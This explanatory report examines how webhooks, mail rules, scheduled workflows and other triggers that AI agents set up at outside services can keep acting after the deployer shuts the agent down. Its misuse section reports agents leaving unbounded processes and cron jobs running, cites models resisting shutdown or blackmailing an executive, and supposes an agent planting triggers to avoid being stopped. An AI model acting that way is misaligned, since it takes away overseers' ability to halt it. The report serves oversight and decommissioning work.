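# Webhooks, Subscriptions and Scheduled Automations That AI Agents Leave with Third-Party Services

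## Why an agent's work can restart after its servers are stopped

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems that are already running, Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their tools. An agent has direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot could only describe. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and is answerable for stopping it.

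The language model only produces text. A separate program reads that text and carries out the instructions in it, such as sending an email from an account it can access. Perez concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, whatever the model writes. The deployer can shut down the server or revoke the program's passwords, and the model's output will then have no effect.

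An agent's work can restart after its servers are stopped if, while it was working normally, the agent asked third-party services to do something later.

An agent can arrange for its work to restart using ordinary internet tools that predate AI agents. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. Through a bank's API, a program can make a payment without anyone clicking a button. A scheduled job is a stored instruction to run something at a set time or at regular intervals. On many servers this is a "cron job", named after the utility that runs it. A webhook is an HTTP request (the kind of message a browser sends to a website) that a service sends to a registered address when an event occurs, as when a card processor reports each payment to a shop. An OAuth grant is a recorded permission that lets one application act on an account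 at another service without its password. A user creates one by clicking "Allow" to let a scheduling app read their calendar.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists scheduled execution among the features that agents lacked three years ago and that the major systems now document. Its experiments on coding agents also showed that the underlying process can keep running after a stop is reported.

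### The six parts of an external trigger

An external trigger is a stored instruction, held by a service the deployer does not run, that starts an action at a set time or when an event occurs. Suppose an agent has gone to an online workflow service and left the instruction "every Monday at eight, email this week's order to the supplier". Six facts describe it:

- The condition is the time or event that sets the trigger off, here Monday at eight.
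- The holder is the outside service that stores the trigger and acts on it, here the workflow service.
- The owner account is the account at the holder to which the trigger belongs. The agent may have opened a new one, or it may have used an employee's.
- The permission used is whatever entitles the holder to act. Here it is an OAuth grant over the company's mailbox; elsewhere it might be a stored card number.
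- The action is what happens, in this case an email that commits the company to buying something.
- The expiry is the time at which the trigger, or the permission behind it, ends unless someone renews it. This trigger has none.

The six parts are listed separately because one can easily be removed without the others. If the company revokes the mailbox grant (withdraws it before it would expire), Monday's email fails, but the instruction keeps firing every week to no effect. It will work again if somebody reconnects the mailbox for another purpose. If the company instead deletes the instruction and forgets the grant, the workflow service keeps its access to the mailbox, even though no instruction currently uses that access.

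A trigger can also stay active after the reasons for it have gone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information and commitments between tasks, warns that an agent may have had authority for a scheduled action last week and have none today. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offer any mechanism for rolling back what an agent has done. These counts reflect what researchers have studied more than what vendors sell.

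### Callback triggers and hosted triggers

Whether it helps to switch off the deployer's servers depends on where the action takes place.

A callback trigger sends a message to the deployer's own system, which must be running for the agent to act on it. With the card processor's webhook, for example, the processor sends a request to the agent's server when a customer pays, and the agent looks up the order and emails the customer. If the server is off, the request fails and no email is sent. But the webhook is registered in the processor's database, so it remains in place when the server is turned off. If the company turns the server on again months later to recover an old file, and the agent's program starts up with it, the next payment can set the agent working again. The same may happen if a contractor restores the machine from a backup or installs a new agent at the old address.

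A hosted trigger is one whose action the holder carries out itself, whether or not the deployer's system is running. The Monday order is an example. The agent's server was needed only to register the instruction. The workflow service now runs the schedule on its own computers with its own copy of the permission, so the email goes out at eight whatever happens to the agent. Some holders are AI companies, and the action they store can be to run a language model on the agent's old instructions, which seems little different from restarting the agent.

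Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server its program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A hosted trigger can survive a halt at any of these, although a deployer who cuts off the tool interfaces by revoking a permission also disables any trigger that relies on that permission. Perez calls what no halt reaches the "blind spot" of stop, and writes that "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." A hosted trigger is a pending action, so there is still something to prevent, unlike with a sent email, which may be impossible to take back but will do nothing further.

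Shutting down an agent can also trigger a task. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) discusses the environments where developers test AI systems and describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu recommends disabling the task before stopping the agent, which is possible only if somebody knows the task exists.

### An invented example

The example below is a fictional company with twelve employees that imports tea and sells it online. For six months, it runs an AI agent on a rented server to handle purchasing and customer support.

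The agent does the work well enough. One weekend in the second month, the server fails and an order for packaging does not go out, so the agent moves the reorder to an online automation service that does not depend on the server. Nobody told it to do this, though nobody would have objected. Most of what the agent sets up comes about in a similar way.

At the end of the sixth month, the owner decides to stop using the agent. Ten items remain with third-party services after the owner switches off the server, deletes the program and ends the contract with the model's supplier.

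| What the agent left | Holder | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-change subscription | The company's email provider | Tells the agent's server about new mail in the support mailbox |
| Payment-event webhook | The card processor | Reports customers' payments to the agent's server |
| Mailbox forwarding rule | The company's email provider | Copies supplier invoices to an outside bookkeeper |
| Automation workflow | An online automation service | Emails a reorder to the packaging supplier |
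| Assistant task | An AI company's assistant service | Writes and sends replies to waiting customers |
| App permission | The company's online shop platform | Lets a sales-reporting app copy customer records |
| Trial account | A seller of shipping software | Turns into a paid plan on the company's card |
| Recurring payment | The company's bank | Pays a warehouse for storage |
| Open limit order | An online currency broker | Buys US dollars once their price falls to a level the agent set |
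| Blockchain job | An automation network on a public blockchain | Sends digital currency to an overseas grower |

The mail-change subscription and the payment-event webhook are callback triggers, so they produce no work while the server is off. The other eight are hosted, so they keep running. On the following Monday, the assistant task quotes a customer a refund policy that the company changed on Friday. The packaging supplier receives an order for boxes, has no reason to doubt it, and ships them. The currency order is a limit order, which executes only when the price reaches a preset level, so it may sit at the broker for weeks and then spend a large part of the company's cash in an afternoon.

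Two of the eight, the app permission and the trial account, fit the definition a little loosely. The app permission is not an instruction, but it lets the reporting app copy data on the app's own nightly schedule. The seller's terms of business set the trial account's condition and action, and the agent only accepted them. Both belong on the list because, as with the other six, something happens later at a service the company does not run, on authority that the agent used or gave away.

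The company probably wants to keep some of the ten items, such as the ones that send its invoices to the bookkeeper and the rent to its warehouse. Somebody still has to decide which to keep, and nobody has yet because nobody at the company has seen all ten in one place.

### Can the deployer find all ten, and can it end them?

The ten items are spread across nine services, and each service lists only its own. The bank can show the company its recurring payments but not a rule in a mailbox. If the agent kept notes, and the owner did not delete them along with the program, they might have identified the other items. Otherwise the company has to build its own inventory, starting from whatever traces it can find.

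There is some evidence that organisations are bad at tracking and retiring their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of the agents they had, but 82% had found agents they did not know about within the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for discovering and managing software identities and gains from alarming answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, the survey asked about whole agents, which ought to be easier to notice than one line in a mail program's settings, so organisations may miss leftover automations even more often.

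A trigger can be hard to stop even after it has been found. Lu states that a shutdown can only stop activity that is still under the control of whoever orders it, and external triggers are only partly under the owner's control. The tea company does not control the broker's computers, but as a customer it has some right to tell the broker what to do. How much that right helps varies greatly between the services holding the triggers. Anyone who can sign in to the mailbox can delete the forwarding rule in a minute. The trial account may open only with a password that the agent chose and stored on the server the owner has just wiped. For the blockchain job, there may be no one to contact. Even after removing all ten triggers, the company would still need some reason to believe there were no others.

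### Honest mistakes and misuse

For a tea importer, the worst outcome is some unwanted boxes and an embarrassing email, or at most a week of cash-flow trouble. The stakes are higher when people give agents more consequential work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance published on the website of Australia's national cyber security agency, states that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

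Lawmakers have begun to require that people be able to stop AI systems, but have said little about what a stop includes. The European Union's AI Act requires that an overseer can bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not define a safe state. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. None provided for a halt at several places at once. Perez also observes that a halted system leaves scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. The tea company's agent has stopped only in the sense that its server is no longer running.

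An agent can leave processes running without any bad intent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, a chat service and a server to work on, then tried to draw them into endless loops with harmless-looking requests. One agent, Ash, was asked to watch some files until nothing changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped. A researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for ending and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the problems, including that the processes would be "Hard to manage/kill later", but left both scripts running. In another trial, the researchers told two agents to keep replying to each other. The exchange went on for at least nine days, and one of the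 agents set up a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers were trying to provoke this behaviour, so the trials do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The scripts and the cron job also ran on the owner's own server, so shutting it down would have stopped them. An agent that behaved the same way but had an account at an automation service would leave hosted triggers instead, and these would stay active after the owner's server was shut down.

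Deliberate misuse can work the same way. Someone who gains control of an agent for an hour can have it create a forwarding rule that keeps copying mail long after the intruder has lost access. An agent trying to avoid being stopped could do the same, though it is unclear how likely that is. Perez cites experiments in which models under contrived pressure resisted shutdown or blackmailed an executive in most runs. He also cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour it measured. Mistakes like Ash's may well turn out to be the more common cause. The deployer has to do the same search in either case, because a forwarding rule that sends mail to a thief looks much like one that sends it to the bookkeeper on the settings page.

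## How webhook subscriptions are registered, expire and retry

If the agent's server comes back on, the tea company's mail-change subscription and payment-event webhook can set off work again. What they set off depends on how long the service that holds each registration keeps it and how long that service retries failed deliveries. Each service sets its own rules. Some registrations expire within an hour, and others have no end date.

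### Registering an address

Microsoft Graph is the API through which other programs reach the mail, calendars, files and chats that customers keep with Microsoft. Suppose the tea company's support mailbox is among them. To subscribe to it, the agent sends Graph a request that gives the folder to watch, the kind of change to report, the web address to notify, an expiry time and a secret string. Microsoft's *Receive change notifications through webhooks* describes what follows:

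1. Graph sends a validation token, which is a string of characters, to the address.
2. The program at that address has ten seconds to return the same string as plain text.
3. If the string matches, Graph creates the subscription and gives the agent an identifier for it. Otherwise it creates nothing.

The exchange shows that the program at the address is set up to receive the notices, so nobody can send them to an unrelated website. But it shows this only at registration, and a later renewal request can replace the address as well as extend the expiry, according to Microsoft's reference page for renewals. Anyone who obtains the agent's credentials could therefore extend the subscription and redirect its notices with one request.

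Other services require less. According to Google's *Get push notifications*, Google Calendar requires a valid security certificate for the address, then sends a first message that the receiver can ignore. The card processor Stripe requires a publicly reachable address and issues a secret for checking that later messages are genuine. Stripe's support site tells website owners who get unexpected requests from Stripe that somebody has set up an integration with their address, which suggests that customers can register addresses they do not control.

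Permission to create webhooks can give an agent more access than its deployer intended. Stripe warns in *Manage webhook endpoints* that a key with this permission can subscribe to any event on the account, and can then read customer details that it could not access directly. Stripe recommends that people create webhooks by hand in its dashboard where possible. If an agent's deployer did this, someone would also know about each webhook.

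### Delivery and acknowledgement

When a customer writes to the support mailbox, Microsoft Graph usually notifies the agent's server within a minute. The notice includes the secret string from the registration, so the agent can check that the notice came from Graph. A basic notice identifies the new message but doesn't include its text, which the agent has to fetch separately.

The server replies with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 300s redirect the sender, those in the 400s usually mean something is wrong with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server failed. Graph treats any code in the 200s as an acknowledgement and does not send that notice again.

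An acknowledgement means the server has received the notice, but the agent may not have acted on it yet. If the work takes more than ten seconds, Microsoft advises storing the notice in a queue, replying at once and doing the work later. Stripe gives similar advice. A queue saved on disk remains after somebody stops the agent. If the tea company's owner switches the server off with forty notices waiting, the agent may work through all forty when the server restarts, even if the owner has deleted the subscription in the meantime.

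### Expiry in Microsoft Graph

Every Graph subscription has an expiry time, after which Graph deletes it. The agent chooses the time, up to a maximum that depends on what it is watching. Microsoft lists about thirty maximums, including these:

| What the subscription watches | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Whether a person is available in Teams, Microsoft's chat program | 1 hour |
| Staff shifts in Teams | 6 hours |
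| Outlook mail, with the content included in each notice | 1 day |
| Chats and channels in Teams | 3 days |
| Outlook mail, with basic notices | 7 days |
| The organisation's list of users and groups | 29 days |
| Security alerts | 30 days |

Graph also has a minimum subscription lifetime of 45 minutes and extends any shorter request to that length. An agent that needs notices for a ten-minute task must therefore either delete the subscription itself, which takes one request with the subscription's identifier, or leave it in place for at least another half hour.

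Computer scientists call a right that lapses unless its user renews it a lease, and the idea is older than webhooks. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for networks in which many computers keep local copies of files from a shared server. In their design, the server requests approval from each computer with a copy before anyone changes the file. A crashed computer cannot answer, and the server cannot distinguish a crash from a slow connection, but it only has to wait until that computer's lease expires.

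When an agent stops responding, expiry lets Microsoft Graph remove its subscriptions without finding out why. Abandoned subscriptions would otherwise accumulate, and Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* gives a limit of 1,000 subscriptions per mailbox across all applications.

To keep receiving notices, an agent has to renew the subscription before it expires by sending Graph a new expiry time. Graph can also send lifecycle notices about the subscription itself, and Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications* describes three kinds. Graph sends the first when the agent needs to reauthorise the subscription, for example because an administrator has revoked the agent's permission or its access token, a short-lived credential, is about to run out. The second reports that Graph has removed the subscription, and the third warns that some notices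 may not have arrived.

If nobody answers a request to reauthorise, delivery may continue for a while and then pauses. The tea company's mail notices would therefore probably stop before the seven days were up. But the subscription remains until it expires, and a program with valid credentials can resume delivery at any time before then.

The lifecycle notices would not reach the owner if they went to the server that the owner has just switched off. Graph lets an agent register a separate address for them, so a deployer could require one that a person monitors. The agent must supply this address when it creates the subscription, and can add one later only by deleting the subscription and creating another.

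### How long a subscription outlasts its agent

How long a subscription lasts after the agent stops depends on how often the agent was renewing it. Suppose the agent renews at intervals of R, and each renewal restores the full lifetime L. If the agent stops at time t after its last renewal, the subscription has L − t left. If the agent stops at a random moment, t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and R, so t averages R/2 and the mean remaining life is L − R/2.

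For a seven-day mail subscription renewed every six days, the remaining life is between one day and seven, and the mean is four days.

A careful developer would renew more often than this, in case a renewal fails. Daily renewal raises the mean to six and a half days. The margin for error is L − R, the time between a scheduled renewal and the expiry. The mean remaining life is that margin plus R/2, so a subscription that can survive a day of failed renewals will outlast a stopped agent by more than a day on average.

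The deployer can reduce only the R/2 term, half the renewal interval, by shortening the subscription's lifetime and the interval together. An agent that requests a 25-hour subscription from Graph and renews it every hour has the same one-day margin as one that requests seven days and renews every six. If the first agent stops, its subscription lasts another 24.5 hours on average, compared with four days for the second. The shorter interval requires 24 renewals a day instead of one every six days. This is trivial work for a program, but each additional request can fail.

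### Google's channels, and webhooks with no expiry

Google Calendar calls its subscriptions channels. They last seven days (604,800 seconds) by default, according to Google's *Events* reference page. An app cannot renew a channel, so it has to create a new one before the old one expires. The two are likely to overlap, and a calendar change during the overlap can reach the agent twice.

Stopping a channel before it expires requires two identifiers. If an ordinary user account created the channel, only that user, working through the same app, can stop it. An owner who has wiped the server may have lost the identifiers. Every message on the channel contains both, so someone who can still receive messages at the address could recover them, but waiting up to a week for the channel to expire would often be easier.

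To receive Gmail notices, an app sends a "watch" request, which it must repeat at least every seven days. Google's *Push Notifications* recommends repeating it daily, which gives the mean of six and a half days calculated above. A "stop" request ends new notices within a few minutes. Google also warns about loops, in which a program responds to a notice by changing the mailbox, which triggers another notice.

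Webhooks at Stripe and at GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, have no such limit. The settings in Stripe's *Create a webhook endpoint* include an address and a description, but no expiry date. A GitHub webhook runs until somebody deactivates or deletes it. GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* notes that a deactivated webhook can be switched on again, while deletion is permanent. An application registered as a GitHub App has a single webhook, which its owner can deactivate but not delete.

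If the tea company's agent had been using a webhook to watch a GitHub project, the webhook could still be there in five years. The only sign on the webhook's settings page that the agent had gone would be the list of recent deliveries, if there had been any.

### When another service does the renewing

Expiry ends an agent's subscription only if the renewals stop when the agent stops. Many developers find renewal a nuisance and hand it to an outside service. In *Receive Gmail push notifications using Google Cloud Pub/Sub*, Torq, which runs automated workflows for its customers, suggests scheduling a workflow every three days to renew a Gmail watch. According to Nylas' *Google Calendar webhooks*, a customer subscribes once with Nylas and does not have to manage Google's channels.

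In such an arrangement, the formula no longer gives how long the subscription will last after the agent's server goes offline. The intermediary keeps renewing it until somebody closes the workflow or the account there. The renewal workflow is itself a hosted trigger. It also makes the subscription look harmless, because someone who checked the expiry of the Gmail watch would always find a date within the next week and might reasonably decide to let it lapse.

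A subscription can also continue after a customer deletes the connection at the intermediary. Nango, which maintains connections between apps, warns that if a customer deletes a Google Calendar connection, Google may keep sending notices until the channel expires. It advises customers to stop the channel first. If they forget, and the intermediary was renewing a seven-day channel every three days, the channel lasts another five and a half days on average.

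### What holders do when delivery fails

Most holders retry failed deliveries because they expect servers to fail now and then. They usually wait longer after each failure, a method called exponential backoff, which gives the server time to recover and avoids flooding it as it restarts. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has an unusually explicit timetable for its webhook service. According to its *Undelivered events*, the service waits 3 seconds after the first failure, then 30 seconds, 5 minutes, 1 hour and 24 hours. The sixth and last attempt comes a little over 25 hours after the first.

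Whether the holder retries can depend on how the server fails. Akamai tries again later if the machine refuses the connection, but it gives up on the message immediately if the deployer has deleted the server's DNS record or the server redirects the request. Google Calendar retries only if the server returns one of four status codes in the 500s. Graph retries for up to four hours if the server answers with an error, but it discards new notices for up to ten minutes at a time when more than 15% of replies are slow. A server that is switched off sends no reply, so Graph may discard some notices meant for that server without retrying them for the full four hours.

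Stripe, GitHub and Shopify, which hosts online shops, have similar settings pages but different webhook rules. GitHub resends a failed delivery only if someone asks, according to its *Redelivering webhooks*. Shopify retries eight times, according to its *Troubleshoot webhooks*, and may then remove the subscription.

| Rule | Stripe | Shopify | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries | For up to three days | Eight times in four hours | None |
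| Recovery by hand | Resend an event for 15 days from the dashboard, or 30 days by typed command | Fetch the missing data from the shop | Resend a delivery for three days |
| After repeated failure | Disables the webhook after several days | Deletes the subscription after eight failures in a row, if an app created it through the Admin API | Records each failure |

GitHub does not automatically retry failed deliveries, but it suggests that developers run a script on a schedule to find them and request them again. If the script runs on a different machine from the agent, the deployer has to find and stop it separately.

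If a webhook has no expiry date, automatic disabling after failed deliveries partly substitutes for one. Stripe disables a webhook after several days and Akamai after 24 hours, though a single request turns an Akamai subscription back on. The service only checks whether something answers at the address, so if the owner replaces the agent with a simple web page that returns a success code to every request, the service will have no reason to disable the webhook.

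Shopify's deletion of failing webhook subscriptions also has exceptions. Shopify's *Verify webhook deliveries* says that deletion applies only to subscriptions that an app created through the Admin API, which is one of several ways to set them up. In a thread on Shopify's developer forum, *Forcing webhook uninstall via 404 not working as expected*, developers described webhooks that survived many failures. One developer had thrown away the access tokens for shops that had uninstalled an app, not realising that the webhooks had to be removed first. Another reported that a single successful delivery resets the failure count to zero.

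The HTTP status code 410 Gone means that an address has closed permanently. Justt, a payment-dispute company, treats a 410 as a permanent failure in its *Webhook Retry Mechanism* and recommends the code to customers who want to end delivery to an address. But Akamai retries after every code in the 400s, and Stripe's guidance makes no exception for 410. Sending the code also requires a running server, so the owner would have to leave a small program at the old address. If the owner can still sign in to the service that holds the webhook, deleting it there is more reliable.

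### If the server comes back within the window

Suppose Stripe sends the tea company's server an average of 40 events an hour (one sale can generate several). The owner switches the server off on Friday evening, and a contractor switches it on again 72 hours later, on Monday evening. By then, 40 × 72 = 2,880 events have failed to arrive, and Stripe may still retry nearly all of them.

A longer outage would not increase this backlog, because Stripe stops retrying the oldest events as new ones join the queue. The maximum backlog is the event rate multiplied by the retry window, so with a four-hour window it would be 160 events.

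Stripe retries each of the 2,880 events on its own schedule, with longer waits between attempts for older events, so they do not all arrive at once. Events for Monday evening's payments arrive alongside those for Saturday's, and Stripe does not guarantee their order. If the agent's program started when the server did, it looks up each order and emails the customer as before.

Some of these events will be stale because the situation has since changed. For example, an employee may have refunded an order or answered the customer personally over the weekend. Stripe does not alter an event after creating it, so an event for Saturday's payment still describes the payment as it stood on Saturday. Shopify's retries also contain the original data, according to its *Updates to webhook retry mechanism*. They go to the original address even if the owner has since changed the subscription's address.

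A retried message can pass the usual timestamp check even when the event it reports is days old. Stripe signs each message together with a timestamp, and its software rejects any message whose timestamp is more than five minutes old, to stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. But Stripe creates a new timestamp and signature for every attempt, so an event from Saturday that is retried on Monday passes. To detect old events, the agent has to check when the event occurred. Shopify supplies that time in a separate header, a labelled line at the top of the message.

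The agent may also receive the same event more than once. If the server fails after the agent has handled an event but before the agent has acknowledged it, Stripe sends the event again. Manual recovery can also cause duplicates, because Stripe continues to automatically retry events that the owner has already processed with a script.

The standard protection is idempotency, which means that handling the same message twice has the same effect as handling it once. Marking an order as paid is already idempotent because a second marking changes nothing, but repeating the step that sends an email sends a second email. To prevent such repeats, the receiving program can use the identifier that Stripe, Shopify and GitHub give each event or delivery. The program keeps a list of the identifiers it has handled, skips the work if a new message's identifier is on the list, and replies with a success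 code either way so that the retries stop. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* notes that a message someone resends keeps its original identifier. Stripe sometimes generates two events for one occurrence, so it also recommends comparing each event's type and the payment or other object it concerns.

Idempotency would not prevent most of the trouble on Monday evening. The agent has never handled the weekend's events, so their identifiers are not on its list, and it will treat them all as new work. The list also omits anything employees did by hand. The agent would need to check each order's current state before acting, and somebody would have to decide how old an event can be before the agent ignores it.

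The owner can avoid the backlog by deleting the webhook before the server comes back online. Disabling it is less reliable. Stripe stops retrying an event if the webhook is disabled when the next retry is due, but continues if someone has re-enabled it by then.

### What expiry costs

An expiry date ends a subscription even if the deployer has forgotten it, lost the password or never knew that the agent created it. No other method described here works in all of those cases. But it also ends subscriptions that people still need. If a renewal fails overnight, the notices stop, and the agent can't distinguish this from a mailbox that is receiving no new mail.

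One Gmail customer reported on the Google Issue Tracker that notifications stopped at 11:10 one morning and did not resume until the customer's program repeated its watch request at five the next morning, about eighteen hours later. Email kept arriving throughout. The watch had not necessarily expired, but a missed renewal would also stop notifications and could leave customers waiting just as long for a reply.

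Services that impose expiry generally provide some way to catch up. Graph has a "delta query", which returns all changes since a given point, and Gmail has a similar request for a mailbox's history. Google's Workspace Events service sends reminders before a subscription expires, since Google permanently deletes it afterwards. With these tools, a failed renewal usually means that data arrives late rather than being lost. A forgotten webhook with no expiry may stay in place for years, so a short lifetime seems well worth the occasional gap for subscriptions that an agent creates on its own initiative.

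An old agent that restarts can undo the benefit of expiry by recreating its subscriptions. Shopify suggests that an app recovering from an outage check which subscriptions exist, create any that are missing and import the data it missed. A well-written agent might do this whenever it starts. If the contractor switched the tea company's server back on after two months, the mail subscription would have expired and every retry window would have closed. The agent could still subscribe again, fetch two months of customer email and start answering it.

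## Mailbox and calendar rules

The tea company's forwarding rule is a hosted trigger, so it copies each supplier invoice to the bookkeeper even if nobody at the company has opened a mail program for weeks.

Criminals who break into business mailboxes use the same kind of rule, so investigators know a good deal about how rules outlast whoever made them.

### How a server-side rule works

A mail rule consists of conditions, exceptions and actions. Microsoft 365, Microsoft's business email and office software, attaches each rule to the Inbox folder on Microsoft's servers, where other programs can read it. A condition can test the sender, the category, or the words in the subject and body, according to Microsoft's *messageRulePredicates resource type*. The actions in Microsoft's *messageRuleActions resource type* include redirecting a message, moving it to a folder, marking it as read and permanently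 deleting it.

When a message arrives, the server works through the user's rules:

1. It compares the message with the conditions and exceptions of the first rule.
2. If the message matches, it carries out that rule's actions.
3. It goes on to the next rule, unless the rule it has just applied includes an instruction to stop.

A rule with the stop instruction can prevent the rules below it from running. If an employee of the tea company creates such a rule to file everything from one supplier and puts it at the top of the list, the bookkeeper will no longer receive that supplier's invoices.

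These steps don't need a mail program. *How to check which Exchange Online Inbox Rule moved email to folder* (Denk, 2024) describes an organisation that read its mail only in web browsers. The server's delivery record still showed that an inbox rule had moved a message to a folder. A few actions do need a mail program. Outlook on a PC, for example, must be open to play a sound when a message arrives.

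An app needs the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission to create a rule, according to Aspose's *IGraphClient.CreateRule*. The permission to read mail is separate, so a deployer can let an agent read and answer messages without letting it create rules. This restricts only agents that work through the API. An agent that operates a web browser signed in as an employee can create the rule on the settings page.

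The app gives the new rule a name, a place in the order in which rules run, and a set of actions. Microsoft's list of rule settings doesn't include an expiry date, so the rule runs until somebody turns it off or deletes it.

### Other settings that act on mail

Inbox rules are one of several ways to make a mailbox or calendar do something later. The others have different owners, and some can have an end date.

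| Setting | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox rule | Acts on messages to one mailbox that meet its conditions | When someone deletes it or turns it off |
| Mailbox-level forwarding | Sends all of a mailbox's mail to another address | When someone clears the address |
| Transport rule | Acts on matching messages throughout the organisation | On an end date, if the administrator set one |
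| Delegated access | Lets another account read the mailbox or send from it | When someone removes the permission |
| Automatic reply | Answers people who write to the mailbox | On an end date, if the user set one |
| Recurring calendar event | Repeats a booking and its reminders | After a set date or number of repeats, or never |

Delegated access is a permission, so nothing happens until somebody uses it. The other five act without anyone signing in.

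Someone who checks only the inbox rules will miss mailbox-level forwarding, which an administrator has to look up with a different command. According to Microsoft's guide to recovering a compromised account, this setting can hold both an internal and an external address. If both are present, only the internal address receives mail. An administrator who cleared the internal address but overlooked the external one would start forwarding the company's mail to the external address. Another setting determines whether the original mailbox keeps a copy. If it doesn't, the staff who use that mailbox may think nobody is writing to them.

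### Business email compromise

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal writes from a real or imitation business mailbox to persuade someone to send money or information. A criminal who has taken over a mailbox can set rules that copy mail to an outside address or hide it from the mailbox's owner.

In January 2026, Microsoft described a campaign against energy companies. After signing in to an employee's account, the intruder created a rule that deleted all incoming mail and marked it as read. The intruder then sent more than 600 fraudulent emails to the employee's contacts. When some recipients asked whether the message was genuine, the intruder answered them and deleted the exchange, so the employee had little chance of noticing.

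Other intruders write narrower rules. Markovic (2026), in *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed*, reported on an investigation by the security company Huntress. In one mailbox, the intruder emailed an outside accountant about payroll. The intruder also changed a rule to catch any message that mentioned payroll, direct deposit, bank or bonus, and five minutes later added a second rule that hid every message the accountant sent. Rules elsewhere in the campaign had names such as "." and "sss" and moved mail to folders that people rarely open, such as RSS Feeds.

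In the Huntress investigation, victims signed in through fake pages that passed their details to the real Microsoft page. The intruder kept the session token, the credential a browser holds after a successful sign-in, and so did not need a password.

Changing the password would not have removed the rules in either campaign. A password or session token lets someone enter the mailbox and change its settings, including its rules, but the provider applies those rules to incoming mail without signing in. MXGuardian's *Checking for Suspicious Inbox Rules and Forwarding Settings in Microsoft 365* warns that rules stay in place after a password reset until someone removes them by hand. Blocking sign-in does not stop the account's mail either. Many companies rely on this when an employee leaves, so that they can close the person's access and still forward new messages to a colleague.

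After a company locks an intruder out, a leftover forwarding rule still sends mail to the intruder. A leftover deleting rule no longer helps the intruder, but the company keeps losing messages. The rules in the energy and Huntress cases hid mail, so they are better evidence that rules persist than that intruders keep reading mail through them.

### How common it is

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists business email compromise as the second most costly type of crime reported to it in 2025, after investment fraud, with losses of $3 billion. SecurityWeek gives the total for all types as $20.877 billion, from 1,008,597 complaints, so business email compromise accounted for about a seventh of losses. The $3 billion covers only reported losses, and it includes cases in which the criminal imitated an address and never entered a mailbox.

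Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) found that business email compromise made up 2% of the threats Microsoft saw over a year but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, compared with 16% for ransomware. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 9 million business email compromise attempts in April 2026, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June. These attempts were fraudulent messages, and about nine in ten opened with a generic line such as "Are you at your desk?"

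Counts of mailboxes that criminals actually entered are much smaller. Huntress recorded 497 successful sign-ins to 97 accounts between 14 July and 22 September 2026 (The Hacker News, *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations*, 2026). Microsoft found that a single phishing operation had compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organisations (Ticong, *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes*, 2026).

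These figures show that break-ins to business mailboxes are common and expensive, but not how many mail rules the intruders created or how many the victims later found.

### Finding the rules

An administrator can watch for new rules as people create them, or list the rules that already exist.

Microsoft 365 records the creation of an inbox rule in its audit log. The security company Elastic supplies a ready-made alert, *Microsoft 365 New Inbox Rule Created*, that searches for this event every five minutes. Elastic rates the alert low severity. That is reasonable because employees often create harmless rules, but busy staff may ignore the alert for the same reason.

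The alert can also come too late to prevent harm. ThreatRoundup's *A Rule Named 'a'* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Reco into eight account takeovers at one organisation. In each account, the intruder made a rule that hid all incoming mail, usually within about 15 minutes of signing in and once within 48 seconds. Reco thought the intruder had probably automated this step and guessed, with low confidence, that AI was used.

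The log is less useful for old rules. Microsoft keeps standard audit records for 180 days by default, which is about as long as the tea company ran its agent. If the agent created the forwarding rule in its first week, Microsoft may delete the record of that within days of the shutdown.

Listing the existing rules avoids this problem. The command `Get-InboxRule` in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool for administrators, shows the rules in a mailbox, and a short script can repeat it for every mailbox in the organisation. ManageEngine, which sells administration software, says PowerShell is now the only built-in way to do this because Microsoft has removed the option from its web-based admin centre. Mailbox-level forwarding, transport rules and delegated access each require a separate command.

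`Get-InboxRule` leaves out hidden rules unless the administrator adds the `-IncludeHidden` switch. A technician at the consultancy Sikich found rules in a hacked account that did not appear in Outlook, in its web version or in the standard PowerShell list. Office Watch found that Microsoft's AI help recommended the command without the switch.

Some hidden rules are harmless. Microsoft's mail server stores automatic replies as hidden rules, as a contributor explained in the forum thread *Out of Office inbox rule in Outlook* (2024), and administrators manage them through different commands.

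Denk ran the command with the switch and still could not find the rule that was moving the organisation's mail. An administrator in that position can send a test message and look up its delivery record. A test invoice that arrives normally is good evidence that nothing is diverting invoices, but weak evidence about messages with other senders or subjects.

### Removing them, and limiting outside forwarding

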